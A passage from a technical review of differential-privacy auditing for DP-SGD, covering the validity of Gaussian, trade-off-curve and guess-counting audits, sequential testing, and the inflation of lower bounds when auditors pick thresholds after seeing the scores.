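| Twice the planned number of steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The Gaussian audit detected all three faults, the trade-off-curve method two, and the guess-counting theorem none. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that common mistakes can change the parameters of the score distributions without destroying their Gaussian shape, which is true of these three. Wrongly scaled noise changes the standard deviation, extra steps multiply the mean score of included canaries by √2, and doubling the sampling rate doubles that mean. None of the faults makes the canaries dependent, so the tests show that the audit is powerful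 when its model holds but leave its validity untested when the model fails. The bounds were also 14% to 28% below the true ε for the faulty code, so a moderate overstatement in the bounds could go unnoticed.

Other faults do more than change a parameter. Cebere and colleagues found a formula in the Synthcity library that sets the noise to zero for certain settings, so the code releases exact values. That code implements a different algorithm from DP-SGD, and such a fault would be obvious from the scores.

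A fault can also break independence while leaving every score Gaussian. Suppose the code draws one random number per step and adds it to all the coordinates. Without a background, all the excluded Dirac canaries have the same score in any given run, so the auditor measures no spread and reports a very large ε. The high estimate is justified here, because anyone could remove the noise by subtracting one coordinate from another. The cosine audit would probably miss the same fault, since dot products between random directions and the shared noise vector still look like independent Gaussian draws.

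False alarms are possible when the amount of noise varies from run to run. Suppose the code uses the published settings in 10% of runs and adds so much noise in the rest that the model leaks almost nothing. The true ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is then about 6.6, because only 10% of runs leak much. An auditor who tests one of those runs with a very large number of canaries will report a lower bound of nearly 7.5. The bound is therefore wrong in up to 10% of runs, although the audit's stated error rate is 5%. More canaries make this worse, because they narrow the confidence region around the value for that run.

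The guess-counting theorem remains valid in all these cases because it relies only on the auditor's coin flips. All three methods can use the scores from the same run, so auditors do not have to choose one in advance. If only the Gaussian audit indicates a violation, as with the doubled number of steps, the auditor should check that audit's assumptions or inspect the code before concluding that the privacy claim is false.

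### Testing canaries one after another

Auditors who assume independent scores can also stop testing canaries once the evidence is strong enough. They cannot do this by repeating an ordinary 5% test after every new score, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. In a simulation in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, a t-test repeated this way rejected a true hypothesis about 24% of the time within 200 observations.

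The sequential audit in that paper (2026) tests a claimed trade-off curve. It sets a threshold for the scores and estimates the rates of false positives and missed canaries. After k scores from each group, it adds to each estimate a margin proportional to

√(log(20 + k/M) / k),

where M is the size of an initial sample. The logarithm makes the margin slightly wider than that of an ordinary interval, so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays near 5% however long the audit lasts. The audit reports a violation when even the enlarged error rates are lower than the claimed curve allows. In the white-box version, a Gaussian fit helps to choose the threshold, but the error rates come from counts. The audit therefore does not extrapolate into unobserved tails.

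The demonstration used scores from one CIFAR-10 training run with 10,000 Dirac canaries on separate coordinates. Each canary's score was the average of its dot products over all steps. The claims were Gaussian curves with different values of μ, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. In 250 repetitions, the audit never rejected μ = 1.4, which corresponds to the proved ε of 6.56. It rejected μ = 1.2 (ε ≈ 5.4) about 35% of the time and μ = 1.1 (ε ≈ 4.9) more than 99.5% of the time. On average, it needed fewer than 3,000 scores per group to reject μ = 1.1 and only a few hundred to reject μ = 0.8.

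The basic theorem behind the audit assumes that the scores in each group are independent draws from one distribution. The paper does not claim that the method is robust to arbitrary dependence, even when the canaries are on separate coordinates. An extension allows weak dependence when the threshold changes during the audit, but it would not cover a disturbance shared by every canary in the run.

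All 250 repetitions resampled scores from the same trained model, so they do not test the assumption. They show how the stopping time varies for those scores, but the absence of false alarms at μ = 1.4 still comes from a single training run.

Stopping early also saves less here than in a multi-run audit, where each new observation requires more training. In a one-run audit, all 10,000 canaries are already included before the auditor examines the first score. Stopping early avoids computing some of the scores, but the audit still requires the whole training run, and any effect of the canaries on the model's accuracy remains.

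## Re-analysis of published audits: choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

Even an audit that allows for every kind of dependence between canaries can claim too much confidence if the auditor chooses the number of guesses after seeing the scores. The guess-counting theorem applies to a number fixed in advance, and a poor choice can give a much weaker lower bound. In the simulation with Gaussian noise and a true ε of 4.38, guessing all 100,000 coins gives a lower bound of about 0.8, while the best number of guesses gives 2.675. Many auditors therefore try a range of numbers on the same scores and report the highest bound. In multi-run audits, they do the same with the threshold. Dorseuil and colleagues call the resulting error "selection bias". To measure it, they simulated audits with a known answer and repeated six published ones.

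### Why the best of several 95% bounds is not a 95% bound

A 95% lower bound may exceed the true ε in up to 5% of audits. An auditor who computes several bounds and reports the highest is wrong whenever any of them is too high, which happens more often than with a single bound.

Suppose an algorithm leaks nothing, so its ε is 0 and every guess is right with probability ½. The auditor considers guessing "in" for the 5, 8 or 11 highest scores. At δ = 0, the theorem gives a positive lower bound, which is false here, in the following cases:

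| Guesses | Correct guesses needed | Probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 8 | at least 7 | 3.5% |
| 11 | at least 9 | 3.3% |
| Best of the three | any of the above | 6.3% |

The error rate stays within the 5% limit for each number of guesses alone, but exceeds it when an auditor tries all three. The combined probability is less than the sum of the three because the guesses overlap. An auditor who gets the top five right is more likely to do well on the larger sets, which include those five. Trying more numbers raises the error rate further. Correlation between canaries does not cause this increase.

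Steinke and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their preprint. They tried several combinations of "in" and "out" guesses, reported only the highest result, and noted that this multiple testing lowers their confidence. They added that earlier audits had done the same, and that an auditor could choose the numbers of guesses on separate data.

Picking whichever threshold looks best tends to overstate μ, the distance between the two Gaussian means in standard deviations. Measured error rates scatter around the true trade-off curve, and the search picks the threshold where chance raises the estimate most. Others have defended the search on the grounds that every point on a Gaussian trade-off curve implies the same μ, but as Dorseuil and colleagues reply, this holds only for exact error rates.

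### A simulation with a known answer

Dorseuil and colleagues simulated audits to find out how often the search gives a false bound. They drew scores from two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ, computed a 95% lower bound on μ at every threshold, and kept the highest. They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. The table gives the percentage of audits in which the reported bound was above the true μ.

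| True μ | 100 scores per group | 1,000 scores per group | 10,000 scores per group |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 15.3% |

At worst, the search gave a wrong bound almost four times as often as the auditor claimed. With more scores, the bounds came closer to the true value but exceeded it more often. At 99% confidence, the highest error rate was 3.0%, again with 10,000 scores, and the error rate stayed within the permitted 1% in every setting with 1,000 scores or fewer.

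With a threshold fixed in advance, the bound was too high in at most 0.3% of audits, far below the permitted 5%, because the auditor puts a separate 97.5% confidence limit on each of the two error rates. Each limit adds a margin of 1.96 standard errors. If the two standard errors are equal, the margins add up to 3.92 standard errors, but the standard error of the combined estimate is only √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large as either one, since the two estimates are seldom both far off in the direction that raises the bound. The bound is then too high only if chance moves the combined estimate by 2.77 of its own standard errors, which has a probability of 0.28%. Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores must offset this extra margin before the bound is too high in more than 5% of audits, which helps explain why the audits with 100 scores stayed within the permitted rate.

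All the simulated scores were independent, so these error rates apply to multi-run audits. The rate for a one-run audit could be higher or lower. Guess counting uses a single confidence limit, so it lacks the extra margin from combining two, and even a short search can raise the error rate above 5%, as in the example with three numbers of guesses. But with Gaussian noise, the guess-counting bound is so far below the true ε that an inflated bound will rarely exceed it. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the white-box audit of Steinke and colleagues at a proved ε of 8, the searched bounds averaged 3.57 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so a false alarm would require a result about 16 standard deviations above the average.

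The fourfold excess comes from the Gaussian simulation, although they write in the abstract that published audits violate the proved upper bounds that often. They did not measure coverage on trained networks, where the true ε for a particular attack is unknown and a reliable estimate would take many repetitions.

False alarms are more likely in multi-run audits whose bounds come close to the proved ε. In a repeat of the white-box audit from *Tight Auditing*, the searched bounds averaged 6.83 at a proved ε of 8, with a standard deviation of 1.03. If the results are roughly normal, about one audit in eight would produce a bound above 8 and report a violation even though the code is correct.

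### Ways to correct for the search

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of "in" and "out" guesses before seeing any scores. An auditor can choose sensible numbers by simulating scores for the claimed ε. The bound is then valid, but it may be low if the real attack behaves differently from the simulated one. The method in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang et al.) may make a fixed choice less risky. It treats the released guesses as order statistics, the highest-ranked values in a sample, so it accounts for the auditor having kept only the most confident guesses. In the paper's experiments, the auditor did not have to choose between a few accurate guesses and many less accurate ones. Agrawal and colleagues' Gaussian audit has no threshold to choose.

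An auditor who wants to learn the best number from the data has three main options:

- **Held-out canaries.** The auditor splits the canaries into two random halves, uses one half to pick the number of guesses, and calculates the bound from the other.
- **Bonferroni correction.** The auditor lists m numbers of guesses in advance and allows each bound an error probability of 5%/m. The chance that any of them fails is then at most 5%, however they depend on one another.
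- **K-fold selection.** The auditor divides the canaries into K groups, chooses the number of guesses on one group and computes a bound on the rest. Each group takes one turn at this. With K = 5, each bound gets an error probability of 1%, and the auditor reports the highest of the five.

An auditor can choose the threshold using half of the canaries and run the audit on the other half, even though both halves share a model. At δ = 0, the guess-counting proof limits the accuracy of each guess regardless of the other coin flips, so the theorem still applies to the second half after the auditor has seen the coin flips for the first.

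A positive δ adds a complication that Dorseuil and colleagues do not discuss. The held-out scores come from the trained model, so the chosen number of guesses depends on the algorithm's output. The theorem for a fixed number of guesses does not strictly cover this case. Steinke and colleagues give a variant that does, but it needs a larger correction for δ. The same applies to K-fold selection. A Bonferroni correction avoids this problem because every number on the list is fixed in advance.

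All three methods lower the bound even when the search would have gained nothing. Take the earlier example of 200 correct guesses out of 210, at δ = 0, and suppose the proportion of correct guesses is the same in every part of the data:

| Method | Guesses used | Confidence for each bound | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number fixed in advance | 210 | 95% | 2.45 |
| Half the canaries held out | 105 | 95% | 2.22 |
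| Bonferroni, ten numbers tried | 210 | 99.5% | 2.21 |
| K-fold, K = 5 | 168 | 99% | 2.19 |

In practice, the K-fold result would usually be slightly higher than this, because the five bounds differ and the auditor reports the largest.

Auditors who train many models have another option, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which covers all thresholds at once. Given n independent scores, the probability is at least 1 − γ that no measured error rate is below the true one by more than

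√(log(1/γ) / (2n)).

For 1,000 scores and γ = 2.5%, this margin is 4.3 percentage points at every threshold. The inequality works well for moderate error rates but is almost useless when the FPR is 0.1%, because the upper limit is 4.4%.

The DKW inequality requires independent scores, so it fails when canaries share a model. In the earlier example of a disturbance common to the whole run, the average FPR over many runs was 3.7%, but the rate in one run was 0.62%. With 10,000 unused canaries, the DKW margin is 1.4 percentage points, so the upper limit for that run would be about 2.0%, still well below the true average. Adding canaries would shrink the margin and move the limit closer to 0.62%, further from the true average.

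At δ = 0, the guess-counting proof gives a bound that holds uniformly over the number of guesses, although Dorseuil and colleagues say that no such bound exists. The auditor adds guesses in the order set by the scores, and the proof shows that the running total of correct guesses does no better at any stage than independent coin flips with success probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). An auditor can calculate how often such flips would reach at least one of the limits chosen for the running total, and set the limits so that this happens at most 5% of the time.

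This joint calculation can be much less conservative than a Bonferroni correction. With 5, 8 or 11 guesses, Bonferroni requires 8 out of 8 or at least 10 out of 11 to be correct, and no result from 5 guesses is sufficient. The actual error rate of this rule is 0.8%. The joint calculation shows that the auditor could also accept 5 out of 5, with an error rate of only 3.4%.

Auditors have to choose their method before they see the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds repeats the selection problem. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest K-fold as a default, since it was the best or second-best valid method in every audit they repeated. Its results also usually varied less than those from holding out half the canaries, because it does not depend on a single split.

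### The recomputed bounds

For the one-run audits, Dorseuil and colleagues trained the same type of Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 Dirac canaries and changed only the final calculation. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions. "Searched" is the highest bound across all the numbers of guesses they tried, and "valid" is the bound from the valid method with the highest average.

| Proved ε | Guess counting: searched | Valid | Change | Trade-off curve: searched | Valid | Change |
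|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −34% | 0.70 | 0.47 | −33% |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.85 | −24% | 1.44 | 1.06 | −26% |
| 4 | 2.04 | 1.67 | −18% | 2.69 | 2.13 | −21% |
| 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 | −13% | 5.18 | 4.39 | −15% |

The guess-counting columns use the theorem of Steinke and colleagues, whose original bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The other columns apply the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues to the same runs and guesses. After correction, this method still gives higher bounds than guess counting, so its advantage does not come from the search.

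These percentages reflect both selection bias and how conservative the valid methods are. The two effects can be roughly separated using the earlier bounds for ideal Gaussian scores, which were about 0.4, 0.9, 1.9 and 3.5 with the best number of guesses fixed in advance. At a proved ε of 1, the searched average of 0.55 is well above the ideal 0.4, while the valid bound of 0.36 is just below it, so most of the fall is probably selection bias. At ε = 8, the searched average of 3.57 is close to the ideal 3.5, so most of the fall to 3.09 is probably because the valid method is conservative. This comparison assumes that the real scores behave like the ideal ones, which is only approximately true.

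The original bounds at ε = 1 and ε = 2 were higher than ideal scores would give. One lucky run could have caused this, but the bounds found by searching over thresholds are still too high when averaged over 16 repeated runs, which suggests that the search raised them.

The published percentages use the method that did best in each row of the table, which an auditor could not have known beforehand. An auditor who had committed to one method could have seen a larger fall. At ε = 8, for example, K-fold selection gives 4.10 for the trade-off curve, a fall of 21% instead of 15%.

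The multi-run audits show a similar pattern, with the largest relative changes at small ε. In the repeat of *Tight Auditing*, the bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04 at a proved ε of 1, and from 6.83 to 5.38 at ε = 8. The gap to the proved ε of 8 more than doubled, so the audit no longer looks nearly tight. For the black-box audit of Annamalai and De Cristofaro, the bound fell by 74% at ε = 1 but by only 12% at ε = 10, from 9.14 to 8.06. K-fold selection instead raised the bounds of Jagielski and colleagues by 16% to 40%. They had chosen their threshold on separate models, which is valid but discards half the scores.

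### An uncorrected search in a 2026 audit

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026), Modi and colleagues explain why the search is invalid, describe the Bonferroni and holdout corrections, and quote an admission in *Tight Auditing* that the practice is "technically not valid". Yet in their own one-run audit, with 500 mislabelled images, they tried every pair of numbers of "in" and "out" guesses and reported the largest lower bound on ε without correcting for the search. That bound was 0.20 without their filtering defence and 0.10 with it.

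With 500 canaries there are more than 125,000 such pairs, and a search this large can easily produce a bound of 0.20 by chance. Suppose the algorithm leaks nothing, and the auditor counts the correct "in" guesses from the highest score down to the first mistake, and the correct "out" guesses from the lowest score up to the first mistake. The two counts add up to five or more with probability 7/64, or about 11%. The auditor can then choose the pair that includes only correct guesses, and five out of five certifies ε ≥ 0.20 by the guess-counting theorem at δ = 0. The search would also find other lucky patterns, so the true error rate is higher than 11%. Modi and colleagues used trade-off curves, which could give a different bound for the same guesses. Even so, bounds of 0.20 and 0.10 from such a search are weak evidence of any leakage, or of any benefit from the defence.

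They argue that uncorrected bounds are useful for comparing training methods, and say that their defence lowers the bound under every way of reporting it. An appendix gives corrected figures for most of their audits, but not for the one-run audit. For a blank canary on MNIST at a proved ε of 10, the bound without the defence was 3.71 with the threshold search and 1.58 when half of the 400 models were used only to choose the threshold.

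The correction can reverse a comparison. In another audit, Modi and colleagues compared models trained with all 500 mislabelled images to models trained with none. This measures group privacy, so the values are not bounds on the ordinary ε. With the threshold search, the result was 3.54 without the defence and 2.67 with it. With half the models held out, it was 1.18 without the defence and 1.43 with it.
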